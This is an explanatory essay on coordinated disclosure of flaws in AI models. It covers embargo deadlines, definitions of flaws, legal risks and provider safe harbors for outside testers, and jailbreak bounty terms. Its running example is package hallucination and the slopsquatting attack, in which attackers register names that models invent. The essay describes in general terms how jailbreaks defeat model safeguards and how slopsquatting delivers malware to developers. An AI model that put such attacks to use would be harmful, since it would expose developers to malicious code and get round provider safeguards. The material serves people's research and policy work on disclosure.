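# Disclosing flaws in AI models to their providers, and deciding when to withhold exploitable material

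## How software flaws are disclosed, and why language models are different

Vulnerability disclosure means telling others about a security weakness in a product, usually first the company that can fix it and later the public. The software industry has argued over how to do this for more than thirty years and has settled on fairly stable practices. Those practices have only partly carried over to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. People outside the companies that build these models regularly find flaws in them, such as a wording that gets past a model's safeguards. Like someone who finds a security hole in a web browser, they must decide how to prove the flaw, whom to tell, how long to wait and how much to publish. But because models differ from browsers, some of the answers that work for browsers work poorly for models.

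### Who takes part

The usual terms for the roles in disclosure come from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated the disclosure of software vulnerabilities since 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*. A finder discovers the weakness. A reporter, usually the same person, tells the vendor, which is the company or project that makes or maintains the product. Deployers have to install the repair. A coordinator is a neutral party that passes information between the others and helps them act together. One organisation can hold several roles. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* gives the example of a cloud company that is both vendor and deployer. For AI, the vendor is the provider, the company that develops or serves the model. A provider that serves its model over the internet is likewise both vendor and deployer, so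 its changes reach every user at once and users don't have to install anything.

Finders turn to a coordinator when a case involves many vendors, when a dispute has stalled it, or when they lack the time to see it through. Coordinators also have limited capacity, and CERT/CC warns that they must choose which cases to take.

CERT/CC divides a case into phases, from discovery and reporting through repair to public awareness and deployment. It summarizes the process as two questions that everyone involved keeps asking: "What should I do about what I know?" and "Who else needs to know what, and when?" The case ends when nobody involved has anything more to do or anyone else to inform.

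### Silence, full disclosure and the middle course

Most of the dispute has been over the second question. The argument for silence is that attackers cannot use a flaw they have not heard of. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* also mentions vendors who want to protect trade secrets or avoid bad press, and who sometimes enforce silence with non-disclosure agreements. Some vendors fix the product and tell only their own customers. This protects everyone if the vendor can reach them all, but it usually can't for widely used or open-source software. It is hard to tell how well silence works, because undisclosed vulnerabilities leave no public record of what became of them. But silence protects users only until someone else finds the same flaw, and it gives the vendor little reason to hurry. It remains common. Most bug bounties, the programmes that pay finders for reports within a stated scope, still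 let the company decide whether to publish, according to *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026), an overview on the disclose.io blog.

Under full disclosure, the finder publishes everything at once, typically with a proof of concept (a demonstration that the attack works in practice) and sometimes without having told the vendor. Defenders argue that users deserve to know the risks so they can protect themselves or buy something else, that public pressure gets vendors to act when private letters do not, and that other researchers need the details to confirm a finding. Critics object that attackers can read the same details before a fix exists. eWeek's *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions* quotes Chris Betz of Microsoft complaining about information that comes without "a stated path to further protections".

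Coordinated disclosure lies between the two. The finder tells the vendor privately, and both keep the flaw secret for a period called the embargo. CERT/CC describes the aim as reducing the adversary's advantage while the flaw is being fixed. The details become public once a fix is ready or the embargo ends. Even then, the finder may choose what CERT/CC calls limited disclosure, in which the public learns enough to take precautions but does not get the proof of concept.

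This leaves open how long the embargo should last and who decides.

### How fixed deadlines arose

For a long time vendors decided when flaws were disclosed, and some people objected. One recollection in flyingpenguin's *The Beginning Wasn’t Full-Disclosure* describes the Bugtraq mailing list, where people posted vulnerabilities openly from 1993, as a reaction to CERT's handling of reports. Others kept reporting privately and grew frustrated more gradually. Google's researchers let vendors set the timing for over a decade. Project Zero (2019), Google's team for finding unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software, says that many fixes took more than six months and some reports never led to a fix.

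*Are Vulnerability Disclosure Deadlines Justified?* (McQueen, Wright and Wellman, 2011) names three groups that had recently set deadlines for vendors: the security firm Rapid7, Google's security team and the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), which buys vulnerabilities from finders and reports them to vendors. After the deadline, which ranged from 45 to 182 days, the groups might publish a flaw whether or not the vendor had fixed it. If a vendor had not patched a bug within 15 days, Rapid7 took it to CERT, which went public 45 days after the first report. In Dark Reading's *Researchers Throw Down Vulnerability-Disclosure Gauntlet*, a researcher complained that vendors who could take as long as they needed "took more time than they needed". Microsoft refused to commit to any timetable, and Mike Reavey, who ran its security response centre, argued that no single period suits every vulnerability.

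The 90-day deadline that became standard was a compromise. When Google (2015) extended Project Zero's limit to the rest of the company, it compared the limit with CERT's 45 days and ZDI's 120 and called its choice "middle-of-the-road". The case for having a deadline was stronger than the case for setting it at 90 days. A slow repair does users no harm if only the finder and the vendor know of the vulnerability, but it leaves them exposed for longer if attackers know too. Project Zero had growing evidence that attackers were finding or buying many of the same bugs.

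Judging by Project Zero's own figures, the pressure seems to have worked. By July 2025 it had put 2,131 vulnerabilities under the 90-day rule and had published only 95 of them before users had a patch. One vendor's response became 40% faster over seven years, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. But these figures come from the team that designed the policy, and the team acknowledges that some vendors prioritized its reports over those without a deadline. Part of the gain may therefore have come from slower fixes for bugs that other people reported. Critics object that publishing an unfixed bug endangers users. Project Zero answers that its reports usually cover only one part of an attack that needs several, and that an attacker able to build the other parts could probably have managed without the report.

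AI has since weakened the case for long embargoes. In November 2026, Project Zero, in *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026), and Anthropic, in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), announced shorter deadlines for the software bugs they report to others, because models now rediscover such bugs too quickly for them to stay secret.

### From "vulnerability" to "flaw"

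Everything so far concerns vulnerabilities in the strict sense. The international catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), managed by the non-profit MITRE, covers weaknesses that someone can exploit to damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. A hiring model that marks down one group of applicants does no such damage, nor does a chatbot that flatters its users into bad decisions. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, observed that many of the bias reports in the news fall outside the definition for this reason, and so outside the processes that software security has built for handling reports. They proposed the term "flaw" instead, meaning any unexpected behaviour of a model outside the defined intent and scope of its design.

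Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, who built a common reporting form after comparing a dozen existing ones, adopted the word with a somewhat different meaning and set three others beside it:

- A **flaw** is a set of conditions or behaviours that allow someone or something to violate a policy, explicit or implicit, on the safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. It need not involve bad intent, and it need not have hurt anyone yet.
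- An **incident** is an event in the real world that has already led to harm, loss or a policy violation.
- A **hazard** is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. Safety engineers use this term.
- A **vulnerability** has the same definition as a hazard, word for word, but is the term that security professionals use for threats to software.

The last two share one definition because they come from two professions that developed separately. The form distinguishes them with questions about whether the flaw has already caused an incident and whether someone with bad intent could use it.

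The two definitions of "flaw" also differ on whether the provider must have documented the expected behavior, which matters to finders. Cattell and colleagues measure a model against its provider's documentation, so a model has few flaws by their definition if its provider promises little. They acknowledge that their process doesn't work for one base model from the French company Mistral, meant for other developers to build on, because its documentation is too sparse. Under the FLARE-AI definition, a model can be flawed if it violates an unwritten expectation, such as that a coding assistant should not send people to software that does not exist.

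Cattell and colleagues propose judging flaw reports against an extended model card, which each provider publishes to describe its model's intent (what it is for, with measurable targets where possible) and scope (its limits, including known problems the provider will not solve within the next year). One of their sample targets, for a malware detector, is a false positive rate of 0.001 and a false negative rate of 0.1. A finder submits sample inputs with outputs that the model should not have produced, and argues that they breach the card. The provider first checks whether the samples support the claim, then whether the behaviour is within scope and contrary to the intent. It may reject the report on either count, or because the finder chose a statistically unrepresentative sample.

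A finder whose report fails can appeal to a panel of independent adjudicators. In ordinary software disclosure, the finder's main recourse against a dismissive vendor is to publish and campaign. Cattell and colleagues thought publicity was a poor way to settle disputes about bias or political speech, because a misleading sample can damage a provider and a provider can easily dismiss a valid complaint. The panel can demand the data behind a statistical rejection and examine them in confidence if they are too sensitive for the finder to see. If the data do not refute the report, the panel recognises the flaw and the provider must start on a remedy. The panel also considers harms from unforeseen uses that the card does not cover. It decides whether the use is common, weighs how severe and widespread the harm is, and consults the provider about technical constraints. It may then recommend accepting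 the flaw, revising the card, taking interim measures or telling the public.

Software has precedents for such a panel in MITRE's role in disputes over CVE entries and in the mediation services of bug bounty platforms. Cattell and colleagues expect finders and providers to settle the great majority of cases without the panel. But implementation depends on the providers, and if one stays out of the scheme, the finder is no better off than before. Cattell acknowledged in AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration* that no one had tried the process when the proposal appeared. The first test was to be an exercise at the DEF CON 32 hacker conference.

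### Packages that do not exist

One flaw shows how poorly the older disclosure arrangements can fit language models. Programmers rarely write all their code themselves. They install ready-made components, called packages, from public registries such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. A single command containing the package's name downloads and installs it. *Package Hallucinations* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025) describes uploads to these registries as anonymous and without rigorous oversight. Attackers have for years uploaded malware to them under names that resemble those of well-known packages.

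Coding assistants are a new source of wrong package names. A language model generates likely continuations of text, so it can produce a plausible name for a package that does not exist. This is called a package hallucination. Suppose a programmer asks for help with an old file format, and the model tells her to install "wholly imaginary package" (a stand-in that neither registry would accept, because it contains spaces). Normally the install command fails and she loses a minute. But if an attacker has registered the name and uploaded malicious code under it, the command succeeds and her computer runs that code. Registering hallucinated names for this purpose is called slopsquatting, from "slop", slang for careless machine-made output, and "typosquatting", the older trick of registering misspelt names.

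In the FLARE-AI vocabulary, the model's tendency to invent names is a flaw. A safety engineer would call it a hazard, and a security specialist would call it a vulnerability. The first infected computer is an incident.

Three parties are involved, and none of them can solve the problem alone. The model provider can make the invented names rarer but cannot control what anyone registers. The registry can remove a malicious package, but it did not produce the bad advice and has no list of the names that models will invent. The developer decides whether to install the package and suffers the consequences, often with only a confident answer to go on. Checking each suggested name against the registry is the obvious safeguard, but Spracklen and colleagues point out that a name passes this check once an attacker has registered it. In CERT/CC's terms, the provider is the vendor and the developer is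 something like a deployer, but the registry has no natural place in the scheme. It is shared infrastructure, which many people depend on and neither the finder nor the provider owns. This is also why proving the danger is awkward, and why researchers who measured the problem chose not to register any of the names.

### What changes when the faulty thing is a model

The disclosure process used for software works fairly well for some flaws in language models. When Google researchers found a way to make ChatGPT emit passages of its training data, they told OpenAI privately and published after the standard 90 days. But a deadline for repair makes sense only if people can agree that a flaw exists and, later, that it has been fixed, and both are harder to establish with a language model.

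An ordinary software bug will usually recur when the same version gets the same input. A model's output involves chance, so the same question may get a sound answer now and a bad one an hour later. Cattell and colleagues say that a model has no clear line between an exploited and an unexploited state. People also expect models to make some mistakes. In an example from the same paper, a report that a spam filter missed one message is nearly useless, and even thousands of missed messages may call only for more training data, but an easy, repeatable way around the filter is worth reporting. The evidence for a flaw in a model is therefore often how frequently it appears, and a provider that tries a finder's prompt once and sees nothing wrong has learned very little. When Spracklen and colleagues repeated their prompts, about 45% of the hallucinated package names came back every time, while others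 never returned.

The finder may not be able to repeat the test either. Most commercial models run on the provider's servers, users often cannot tell which version they are using, and once the provider changes the model, the finder can no longer reproduce the old behaviour to prove it existed. One response is to demand stronger proof. *Securing AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that disclosures about machine learning should more often include working exploits, because laboratory attacks tend to ignore practical obstacles such as gaining access to the system. This is a reasonable standard of evidence, but it also puts more attack material into circulation for systems whose repairs are slow and uncertain.

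A programmer can fix a software flaw by correcting the faulty lines, but fixing a model may mean retraining it, changing its architecture or redefining what it is for, and the fix may be only partial. Spracklen and colleagues retrained models on examples free of hallucinated packages and cut the hallucination rate by over 80%, but the quality of the models' code declined notably. A provider could in good faith decline that trade-off. A later version of a model can also bring the old behaviour back, so Cattell and colleagues want providers to keep the evidence from accepted reports and rerun it periodically. It can be hard to establish that software is fixed, too. Project Zero often exchanges several messages with a vendor before they agree that a bug is fixed, especially when the code runs on the vendor's machines, where outsiders can't see it. Silvanovich no longer makes disclosure depend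 on whether a bug has been fixed.

Finders and developers can also disagree about whether there is a flaw at all. Project Zero reports that it rarely disagrees with software developers about how severe a bug is. By contrast, Adam Gleave, whose organisation FAR.AI tests models for many of the leading developers, complains in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies listen to reports of jailbreaks, inputs that defeat a model's safeguards, but contest their severity, set their own timetables and guarantee no action. When a vendor will not fix a bug, Project Zero publishes the details and treats the bug as an ordinary, non-security defect. This rule transfers poorly to jailbreaks, because publishing one can be harmful even if the provider refuses to call it a flaw.

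A flaw in a language model can also be transferable, meaning that it affects models from several providers and has no single owner. Package hallucination is one such flaw. All 16 models that Spracklen and colleagues tested produced it, the commercial ones in roughly 5% of their package suggestions and the open ones in about 21%. Software has shared components too, and CERT/CC has long experience of cases with many vendors. But Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share flaw reports with competitors, even where the same weakness plausibly affects both, so the finder has to notify each company herself. Every additional recipient makes a leak during the embargo more likely. A coordinator can take over some of this work. Reports made through FLARE-AI can now go to CERT/CC, whose staff will arrange disclosure with the affected developers where a case warrants it, according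 to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms*.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, remove the last assumption, that a fix eventually reaches the people at risk. The provider can release a corrected version, but it cannot recall or alter the copies already on other people's machines. The same is true of any downloaded program, but its users generally want a security patch because the flaw endangers them. When the flaw is a failure of safeguards, the person running the model may benefit from it and so keep the old version. An embargo on such a flaw can still give others time to prepare, but there is no repair to wait for. Package hallucination in an open model is a milder case, since the model's users would mostly welcome a correction if they heard about it.

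## Checking what the law and the provider's terms allow before testing

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can test it on their own computer without asking the company that made it. Testing a commercial model means sending requests to the provider's machines under the provider's terms, so outside testers take on some risk before they find anything. The risk varies with the country, the provider and the kind of flaw. Testers have the least protection when they look for flaws in how a model behaves.

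### What an outside tester risks

The most likely penalty for testing that breaks a provider's terms is a closed account. Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, reviewed the policies of seven large developers and found that none fully protected outside research. The leading companies' terms of service prohibited research on safety and trustworthiness, so anyone doing it risked a ban or legal action. Terms often forbid "reverse engineering" and "automatic data collection" as well. Cohen and Sherrets, in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, warn that broad readings of such clauses deter researchers. Even a test that seems harmless, such as measuring how often a model invents package names, could break these terms because it takes a great many automated queries, and a ban would cut the measurement short.

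Lawsuits and prosecutions are less likely but far more serious. The main US anti-hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), prohibits accessing a computer without authorization or beyond the authorization given. Prosecutors can bring charges under it, and companies can sue. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read it narrowly: a person exceeds her authorization by entering parts of a system that are off limits to her, not by using permitted access for a forbidden purpose. A tester who types prompts into her own account therefore has a good argument that her access was authorized, though the argument is much weaker if she gets the model to reveal other people's data. The Court left open whether a contract alone can put part of a system off limits, and companies have argued along similar lines. Klyman and colleagues recount that when the New York Times sued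 OpenAI, the company alleged that the newspaper's research on ChatGPT amounted to hacking. OpenAI was defending itself against a wealthy opponent, so this is weak evidence of how it would treat an academic, but a university's lawyers may still worry about it.

In 2022 the Department of Justice announced that it would stop charging people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) for good-faith security research. The policy applies only to federal prosecutors, so companies can still sue and states can still charge people under their own laws. It is also unclear how much AI research counts as security research. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had asked the department for guidance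 but had not received it as of January 2026. A study of discriminatory answers probably falls outside the policy. Package hallucination is harder to classify because it is a form of inaccuracy that can expose users to malware.

A second US statute, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), prohibits getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions. Security researchers have one. AI researchers asked for their own in the 2024 round, and the Librarian refused, largely because the Copyright Office thought the statute did not reach most of what they do. According to Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the Office does not regard any of these as circumvention under section 1201:

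- using prompts that bypass a model's safeguards
- opening a new account after a ban
- evading limits on the number of requests

The article was written by people close to the Hacking Policy Council, which had lobbied for this clarification, and they acknowledge that the clarification is not an exemption. Breaking encryption for AI research unrelated to security probably remains illegal. Opening a new account after a ban may breach the provider's terms even if it does not violate the DMCA. A Copyright Office official said in Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* that refusing the exemption was not a judgment on the policy behind the research.

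In the next round, now under way, petitions closed on August 24, 2026, and the Register of Copyrights intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for medical device repair, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*. The Office has sorted the proposals for new or wider exemptions into ten classes and is taking comments until March 2027. Unless one of those classes covers AI research, the 2024 position will probably last until October 2030.

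In the European Union, Directive 2013/40/EU requires member states to criminalize intentional access to an information system "without right", at least where the intruder defeats a security measure and the case is not minor. Under its preamble, a breach of terms of service should not be the sole basis for a prosecution. The NIS2 Directive of 2022 encourages member states to adopt guidelines against prosecuting security researchers, but does not require them to. The United Kingdom's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is stricter. It makes unauthorized access an offence if the person knows they lack authority, even if they mean well and do no damage. Parliament passed the Act without a defence for good-faith research, but reform has been under discussion for years, so a tester in Britain should check the current text. In all these places, the legality of testing depends largely on authorization, which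 a provider can give in writing.

### Evidence that is a crime to possess

A provider's permission does not protect a tester when the output itself is illegal. The main example is sexual imagery of children, which some image models can produce. US federal law requires knowing possession, so this is not quite the strict liability offence people often call it, but a research purpose is not a defence. The statute has a narrow defence for someone who had fewer than three images, promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police, and let nobody else see them. A finder who sent such an image to the provider as proof, as she would with any other flaw, would lose that defence and might also be guilty of distributing it.

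British law treats realistic computer-made indecent images of children much like photographs. A legitimate reason is a defence to possessing such an image but not to making one, and prompting a model may count as making. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorized bodies test whether models can produce these images, which suggests that ordinary testers had little legal room to do so. The law is less strict about text. The Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to hold information likely to be useful to a terrorist without a reasonable excuse, but since 2019 it has listed academic research as such an excuse. This is relevant to people who test whether a model will explain how to make weapons.

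The protection that Klyman and colleagues propose would cover research into outputs that break a company's rules, but not outputs that break the law. A tester who suspects a model of producing illegal images should therefore talk to a lawyer and an authorized body before generating anything. Package hallucination is much easier to test legally, because it is lawful to hold a list of invented package names.

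### What a safe harbor promises

A safe harbor is a promise not to punish or sue researchers who test in good faith and follow stated rules. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, offered an unusually full one. It promised not to sue under any law or its own terms of service over research done through its bug bounty, and it declared that research "authorized" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (Mozilla, 2018). The declaration may protect researchers more than the promise does, because the promise restrains only Mozilla, while a researcher can also cite the authorization to a prosecutor.

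Legal protection doesn't stop a provider from suspending a researcher's account. Klyman and colleagues therefore distinguish a legal safe harbor from a technical one, which would protect vetted researchers from suspensions and limits on their requests. The technical kind is harder to run because an attacker can claim to be a researcher. They suggest that independent reviewers assess researchers in advance, or at least hear appeals from people who think their suspension was unfair. They think this would not shield malicious users, since the protection only covers people who obeyed the law and the disclosure policy. But the company or a court judges that afterwards, so an honest researcher can't be entirely sure she is protected while she is testing.

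A safe harbor also covers only what the company controls. A model provider can authorize every prompt in a study of package hallucination, but it cannot authorize an upload to PyPI or npm, which have their own terms. The same problem arises with models that act as agents through other companies' tools. OpenAI's safety bounty (2026) requires anyone testing the protocol that connects models to such tools to comply with the third parties' terms.

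### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer

The table compares OpenAI's rules as of July 2024, Anthropic's from May 2026, and Google's general bounty rules from February 2025.

| Provider | Promise not to sue | Behavioural flaws | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, for research within its rules | Inside the safe harbor, mostly outside the bounties | After OpenAI authorizes it, which it aims to do within 90 days |
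| Anthropic | Yes, if Anthropic judges that the finder acted in good faith | Outside the programme, though Anthropic invites reports by email | After written confirmation, with no stated period |
| Google | None in the general rules | Outside the AI bounty, though Google invites reports through its products | After "reasonable advance notice" |

OpenAI's wording is the most favourable to someone studying model behaviour. OpenAI says jailbreaks and hallucinations are unsuitable for a bounty because they are not discrete bugs it can fix directly, but it still extends the safe harbor to "model issues research". Klyman and colleagues say that OpenAI added this protection in response to an early draft of their work. In June 2026 OpenAI was still referring researchers to its bounty page for the detailed rules. A finder who relies on the 2024 safe harbor sentence should check that it is still there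 and save a dated copy.

Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) does not cover adversarial testing of models or problems with their answers. The 2026 rules also exclude jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. Anthropic's promise not to sue applies to people who research and disclose vulnerabilities in accordance with the policy, so someone who emails a jailbreak at the company's invitation appears to have no explicit protection. Even for security research, Anthropic reserves "sole determination" of whether the finder acted in good faith. It promises that later changes to the policy will not affect vulnerabilities already disclosed.

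Klyman and colleagues list Google among the companies with legal protections for security research, but its general rules contain no promise not to take legal action, only a reminder that testing "must not violate any law". Google also warns that it may not restore an account it has disabled because of testing, and recommends using a separate account. Its newer AI bounty excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gives as one reason that a jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, which makes the harm hard to assess. This is reasonable when the user is attacking the safeguards, but it fits hallucinated packages badly, because there the user is the victim.

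OpenAI's 2026 safety bounty comes closest to covering that case. It mainly covers account abuse and agents that attackers can hijack, at least half the time, into doing harm or leaking data. It excludes jailbreaks, but OpenAI may also reward reports of a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Package hallucination meets the first condition but arguably fails the second, because retraining lowered the quality of the models' code. Anthropic's rules exclude both hallucinations and dependency hijacking, the broader class of attack in which a developer's software pulls in a malicious component.

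Longpre said in *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, a talk hosted by FAR.AI, that flaws outside traditional software security had no safe harbor. That is an overstatement given OpenAI's clause, but roughly right for the other two.

### Better wording, and who has adopted it

A 2025 paper with 34 authors, which shares its main title with the talk, offers legal language for providers to adopt. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, summarizes the core proposal: a provider should commit to taking no legal action if there is no evidence that the researcher broke its rules of engagement. The provider would publish those rules in a policy that defines flaws broadly, covering safety and trustworthiness as well as security, and exempts people who follow the rules from liability. Unlike "sole determination", this would require the company to have evidence of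 a breach before it could act, and the researcher would not have to persuade it of her good intentions. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) also calls for protection from punitive account bans.

HackerOne (2026) turned similar ideas into a standard text, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, in January 2026. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, take no legal action against it, grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms, and support the researcher if a third party brings a claim over authorized work. These commitments apply only to systems the company owns or controls. Under HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* guidance, the text covers unintended outputs and attempts to get past safeguards, so it applies to behavioural flaws. HackerOne also argues that a company should not decide alone whether research was in good faith, or withdraw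 protection retroactively.

Companies have to opt in to HackerOne's safe harbor for AI research, whereas its older one, for traditional security research, is on by default in new programmes. Adopting the AI version doesn't widen a programme's scope, so a finder should check both the badge on the programme's page and the list of systems the programme covers.

### Why ten state bills still matter to researchers

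Legislators could require such protection, but the current American state bills on advanced AI do not. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), published by disclose.io, examined ten bills in seven states. Four of the bills are already law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. The ten bills create no offences or liability for researchers, but they also contain no safe harbor for good-faith, authorized security research that uses an advanced model.

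The analysts think the chilling effect comes through the providers. The bills require large developers to assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks. A Michigan bill covers any cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model", whether or not the target's owner agreed to it. A developer with that duty has one more reason to refuse a request that looks like hacking, and little reason to find out whether the person asking has permission. The analysts agree that the bills legally concern disasters, with thresholds such as 100 deaths or a billion dollars in damage, far beyond any ordinary security test. But they argue that companies comply by restricting the capability that could in theory cause the disaster, and researchers use the same capability.

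They label this an inference and note that the companies were refusing such requests before anyone drafted the bills. The inference is plausible, but the size of the effect is unknown. The effect would also fall more on people who use a model to test something else than on people who test the model itself. Someone counting the package names a model invents, for example, asks ordinary programming questions and should rarely trigger a filter. The analysts recommend Connecticut's definition of a cyberattack, which requires unauthorized access and so excludes authorized tests. They point out that even this definition only keeps such tests off the list of risks a developer must plan for, and the developer could still treat them as misuse.

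### What permission costs

A finder can get clearer permission by joining a provider's private programme, but she may have to give up control over publication. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of forbidden request. The jailbreak must draw out detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions. Participants get free access to a copy of the latest model with its filters, but must sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may say that the programme exists and that they took part, but they need Anthropic's consent to disclose any jailbreak, even one it has resolved, or to discuss the questions, the safeguards or the models tested. Anthropic may use and publish their submissions indefinitely. OpenAI runs a private programme for the same kind of flaw and in 2026 doubled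 its top reward to $50,000.

There is a good case for secrecy here. The successful prompts could help someone seeking a biological weapon, and a provider can't be sure that a fix blocks every variant. If the test questions leaked, the provider could no longer use them to compare one defence with the next. Details of the filters would save attackers time. The provider may also refuse to let outsiders attack its latest safeguards unless it can control what they reveal.

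One objection is that this embargo, unlike an ordinary one, has no end date. It continues after the flaw is fixed, so the public learns about the safeguards' failures only if the provider agrees. The terms also work badly for flaws that affect several companies. In its policy for ordinary security vulnerabilities, Anthropic tells finders to report similar problems to other providers and promises never to restrict this. The jailbreak programme has no such exception, so as written, a participant would need consent before warning a competitor whose model fails in the same way.

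Companies that choose their own testers may also favour some researchers over others, Klyman and colleagues warn. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI, for example, vets the members of its testing network and commissions their work. Researchers who depend on a company's invitations have a reason to avoid embarrassing it.

The arguments for secrecy justify withholding the prompts, the questions and the workings of the filters, but they are much weaker reasons to withhold the fact that someone broke the safeguards, how long it took, or whether the provider has fixed the problem. A narrower agreement could keep the dangerous details secret indefinitely and let the finder publish the rest after a set period. She should ask for this before signing, while she can still decline. If the provider refuses, she can test through an ordinary account, with less money and weaker legal protection but more control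 over what she publishes. The choice is easier for hallucinated packages, since no bounty here clearly pays for them and a finder gives up very little by staying outside the bounty programs.

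## Whether to register a hallucinated package name as proof

Counting invented package names only shows what models write, but the danger depends on whether anyone installs the packages. The direct way to find out is to register an invented name on PyPI or npm, upload an empty package, and see whether it is downloaded. Two sets of researchers considered doing this within about a year of each other. Spracklen and colleagues, at three American universities, decided against it, while Bar Lanyado, who worked for a security company, went ahead.

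### What the counts show

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) is the baseline study, and it appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. It tested 16 models on programming tasks in Python and JavaScript. About half the tasks came from popular questions on the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, and a model wrote the rest from the descriptions of popular packages. The tested models generated 576,000 code samples.

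Telling which packages a piece of code needs is hard because code usually names modules, the units inside a package, and a module's name can differ from the package's. Only 7% of the output contained an explicit install command, so for every sample the team also asked the same model which packages the code required, and then which packages the original task required, as a confused user might. They compared the answers with lists of every package on PyPI and npm as of January 10, 2024.

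The models named 2.23 million packages, and 19.7% of these did not exist. The rate averaged 5.2% for the three commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the open ones. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%. Many of the invented names were repeats, leaving 205,474 distinct ones.

A hallucinated package name is useful to an attacker only if models keep producing it. Researchers took 500 prompts that had led to an invented package and ran each of them ten more times. The same name came back in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts (a later article by the same researchers gives about 45%) and in none for 39%. However, 81% of the distinct names came from only one of the 16 models tested.

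In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026: two from Anthropic and one each from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. For the paper's fourth version, from November, Churilov checked every package name against the live registries. Across 199,840 responses, between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages mentioned did not exist, depending on the model, which is about the same as the rate for commercial models in 2024. The rate for DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model tested, was 4.8%, so it is now similar to the commercial models. Churilov warns that smaller open models may still perform as they did in 2024. The study did not test assistants that can look packages up before they answer.

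The two sets of rates are only roughly comparable. Churilov read names from install commands and import statements, while Spracklen and colleagues had avoided import statements because they name modules rather than packages. Using import statements caused errors in earlier versions of Churilov's paper, which counted 26 correct imports of real packages as invented names. Fixing this and several smaller errors lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

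Churilov also found 104 names that all five models hallucinate, down from 127 in the earlier versions. A package registered under one of these names could reach users of four providers. More than half of the 104 differ from a real package's name by one added, missing or changed character.

No developer took part in either study. In describing the attack, Spracklen and colleagues assume that users trust the model and install the packages it names. An empty package on a real registry would test that assumption.

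### Four reasons for registering nothing

Spracklen and colleagues say they considered publishing packages with no code under hallucinated names but decided against it for ethical reasons. They granted that a demonstration on a real registry would have "scientific value", but felt that it would be misleading, undermine the integrity of the repository and waste resources, and that someone could interpret it as a violation of the terms of service. They list these four reasons in one sentence without elaborating. Churilov also registered no packages.

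The argument from the terms of service is stronger than they made it sound. Under its *Name Retention* policy, PyPI will remove a project for name squatting, which the policy defines as a package that "has no functionality or is empty". The wording comes from PEP 541, which the Python community adopted in 2018, so it already applied to both groups. An empty experimental upload meets the definition, whatever the uploader's motive. npm likewise rejects content that exists only to "reserve" a name. Its *Dispute Resolution* policy also treats a package name as squatted if the package "has no genuine function", even if a researcher uploaded it to measure something and has no wish to reserve the name.

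Both registries enforce these rules loosely. npm says it does not proactively scan for squatted packages. One package on PyPI is openly labeled as a dummy meant to stop anyone from uploading malware under its name. A draft amendment in the Python forum thread *PyPI as a Project repository vs. Name registry* would have allowed some empty protective packages, for example under misspellings of popular names, but PyPI's current policy has no such exception. A researcher who uploaded one empty package might well hear nothing about it. If PyPI did act, she could lose the package or her account, and PyPI says there is "no basis to reverse a moderation action".

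Whether the upload would undermine the registry's integrity is harder to judge, partly because "integrity" is vague. Here it presumably means that people can rely on names in a registry to lead to real software. PyPI's *Acceptable Use Policy* supports this objection to the upload. It describes PyPI as a platform for installing and running code, "and not for research", and disallows content used for research into vulnerabilities, including for bug bounties. PyPI adapted the policy from GitHub's, which allows the same kind of content because of its educational value, so the reversal looks deliberate. The passage comes under a heading about malware and exploits, and an empty package is neither, but someone who uploads a package to study a vulnerability would struggle to argue that the rule doesn't apply.

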